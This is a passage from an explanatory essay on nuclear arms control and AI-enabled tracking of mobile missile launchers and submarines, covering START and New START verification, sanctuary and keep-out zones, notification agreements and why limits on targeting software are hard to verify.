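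The START treaty of 1991 restricted where mobile launchers could be. Each garrison could hold at most ten launchers and cover at most five square kilometres, inside a deployment area of at most 125,000 square kilometres. By Li's figures, a single 100-kiloton warhead could destroy all ten launchers in a compact garrison, but covering a whole deployment area would take about 7,600 warheads. The limits made launchers in garrison easy to count but also easy to destroy, so the treaty let either side disperse its launchers without limit in a crisis and suspend much of the monitoring.

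This compromise can work because checking a treaty requires much less information than a disarming strike, for which an attacker would have to locate every launcher at the same moment. Suppose that every permitted launcher carries a registered number and that one launcher in ten is illegal. If inspectors see 20 launchers at random over a year, they have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one illegal launcher. The real chance would be lower because a cheating state would hide its illegal launchers more carefully than the others.

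AI makes the compromise riskier for the state that hides its launchers. Displaying launchers in the open would give a rival the labelled pictures of them that developers now lack. An attacker could also use an official total to work out how many launchers it still had to find. Russia, which has many mobile launchers, might find the risk acceptable. Pakistan or North Korea would risk much more, because uncertainty about the size of their forces helps protect them.

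New START, signed in 2010, kept the bans on interference and concealment, though it allowed shelters and the usual covering of missiles at their bases. It gave each side up to 18 inspections a year, data on the other's forces twice a year, and an identifying number for each missile and bomber. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty was the last to apply the bans to American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, so the bans ended when it expired in February 2026. China has never accepted such rules.

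At the 2026 conference, Russia and China urged the United States to consider Moscow's offer to respect New START's limits for one more year. That would cap the number of weapons but not bring back inspections. The United States wants talks that include China. A Chinese official told the conference that such talks were an attempt to shift American responsibilities onto others, and that China had "no interest in them".

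### Limits on searching

Rose Gottemoeller suggests in *The Standstill Conundrum* that nuclear-armed states declare each other's second-strike forces a sanctuary and promise not to target them. States could easily make this promise, but they could not verify that a rival's war planners were keeping it. The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other, but either could have restored the old targets within minutes. A sanctuary would also leave intelligence agencies free to track second-strike forces, which is the slow part of preparing an attack.

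Areas closed to anti-submarine operations would do more to limit the risk. If American attack submarines stayed out of a circular bastion of 3 million square kilometres, they would need about two days at 20 kilometres an hour to reach its centre. But Russia could prove a violation only by detecting a quiet American submarine, and publishing the evidence would reveal how well its sensors worked. An enemy would also know to search the closed area. By Stefanick's calculation, ten attack submarines would take 63 days to sweep the whole bastion, but about six days to sweep an area a tenth of that size.

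Russia and China would gain most from closed areas because they keep their missile submarines near home. American, British and French missile submarines patrol the open ocean, where a closed area large enough to protect them would block ordinary naval operations. The United States would therefore give up a real military option for little protection in return. It might still agree to keep surveillance aircraft away from areas where launchers patrol, as Acton proposes, because Russia or China could at least see most aircraft on radar.

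Keep-out zones around satellites would have the opposite effect, because they would protect surveillance, including surveillance of mobile launchers. They would mainly benefit the countries with the most satellites. They could still be worthwhile for early-warning satellites, because a state that suddenly lost one might think an attack had begun. Many of these satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites drift past each other slowly. A satellite drifting by one degree a day would take more than three hours to cross 100 kilometres, enough time to ask its owner what it was doing. In low orbit, two satellites approaching each other at 15 kilometres a second, which is possible there, would close the same distance in seven seconds.

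Other states could monitor compliance with such a zone using ground radars and telescopes, but the zone would not protect a satellite from jammers or lasers on the ground. The United States also voted against the resolution on openness in space, which suggests it would be reluctant to negotiate a zone.

States could limit the tracking of mobile launchers by capping the number of radar satellites, which are easy to count. But the United States and China want them to find ships, aircraft and troops, and a cap low enough to protect launchers would leave both countries with too few satellites for a conventional war.

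### Rules for forces and crises

If China put its nuclear and conventional DF-26s in separate units to reduce entanglement, the United States would probably want proof. New START allowed inspectors to use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not a nuclear warhead, and similar checks could work at conventional DF-26 bases. But these checks would also give American forces a reliable list of conventional missile bases to attack in a war over Taiwan.

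The Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, and to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Nobody can verify a promise about intentions, but a state can make it more believable by storing warheads away from missiles, as China does with nearly all of its own. Such a pledge, like no first use, would rule out a nuclear disarming strike but not a conventional attack on launchers, which is where AI-enabled targeting helps an attacker most. States with strong conventional forces would gain, while Pakistan and North Korea would lose the nuclear threat they rely on against a stronger army.

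Under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan each promise not to attack the other's nuclear installations, even with conventional weapons, and they exchange lists of these installations every January. The lists are secret, but neither state is likely to include the places where it hides its weapons. In May 2025 an Indian air marshal claimed not to have known of any nuclear installation in the Kirana Hills, which suggests that Pakistan had not listed one there.

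Notification agreements require states to give up much less. Since 1988 an agreement has required the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of tests of long-range ballistic missiles, including the launch and impact areas. A state could also announce that launchers were about to leave their garrisons for an exercise without revealing where they would go. This would make a dispersal less alarming, though a state planning an attack could announce a false exercise. Such rules are among the most realistic options because both sides gain from them.

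Rules about incidents help less with submarines. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships to keep their distance and banned mock attacks, but it did not stop submerged submarines from trailing each other. In 1993, the American attack submarine *Grayling* collided with a Russian missile submarine in the Barents Sea.

### Why software is harder to limit

Limits on image classifiers would be harder to verify than limits on missile launchers. A launcher is a large vehicle that takes time to build, in a factory that satellites can watch, whereas a country can copy a classifier in seconds and run it anywhere. It can also retrain a classifier that finds fuel lorries to find missile launchers, and newer models need fewer pictures for this. Inspectors who found only a lorry detector could not be sure that it wouldn't be retrained within a week.

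A thorough inspection would also help the other side fool the software, because attacks on a classifier work better when the attacker knows its weights. No armed force would willingly show a rival the weights of software used to find that rival's missiles.

Gottemoeller accepts that the hardware limits of older treaties will not be enough, and that the history of controlling technology is discouraging. But she notes that better sensors and data analysis would also help inspectors. Perry World House thinks the speed of AI progress is a smaller obstacle than people assume, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Companies have also published some of their testing standards, which negotiators could cite without exposing military secrets. These standards could help with rules on how carefully a state tests its software, but not much with a ban on finding launchers, since a well-tested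 program would be better at finding them.

The Arms Control Association suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A state could not inspect its rival's firebreaks, but it would have good reason to install its own.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) makes the more modest proposal that each side share its analysis of particular systems and let the other correct it. This requires no verification, and it might have reassured China about an American satellite meant for tracking ships. But China could not explain which kinds of tracking it feared most without revealing where its forces were weak.

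### Hiding better instead

A state that does not expect an agreement can start at once to protect its forces on its own, by adding mobile launchers, decoys and backup communications. Gottemoeller doubts that building more missiles would help if sensors could find each new one immediately. She also notes that nuclear and conventional forces compete for money.

Some of these measures would make future treaties harder. If Russia revived the idea of putting nuclear missiles in ordinary-looking lorries, the launchers would be very difficult to target but also nearly impossible to count. The United States might then greatly overestimate their number and build more weapons in response. Backup communications do not have this problem, because they help a government keep control of its forces without hiding how many it has.

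The strongest objection to limits on surveillance is that the states best at it have the least reason to accept them. The United States also uses its surveillance satellites and software in conventional wars, and in November 2026 Bessent still said that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

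Gottemoeller replies that the American lead will not last. Writing in 2021, she expected the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all to lose the protection of concealment at about the same time, in 20 to 25 years. If she is right, all five share an interest in limits. Her warning has a precedent in SALT I. The United States was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile when it negotiated that agreement, which did not restrict multiple warheads. By the late 1970s, Soviet missiles with multiple warheads threatened American silos.

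But some countries' forces will probably become easy to find before others'. Launchers on land, on which Russia and China rely heavily, are already easier to find than the quiet submarines in the open ocean on which the United States relies. An agreement to limit searching would therefore protect Russian and Chinese forces more than American ones for many years, and Washington would want something in return, such as limits on the number of Chinese warheads.
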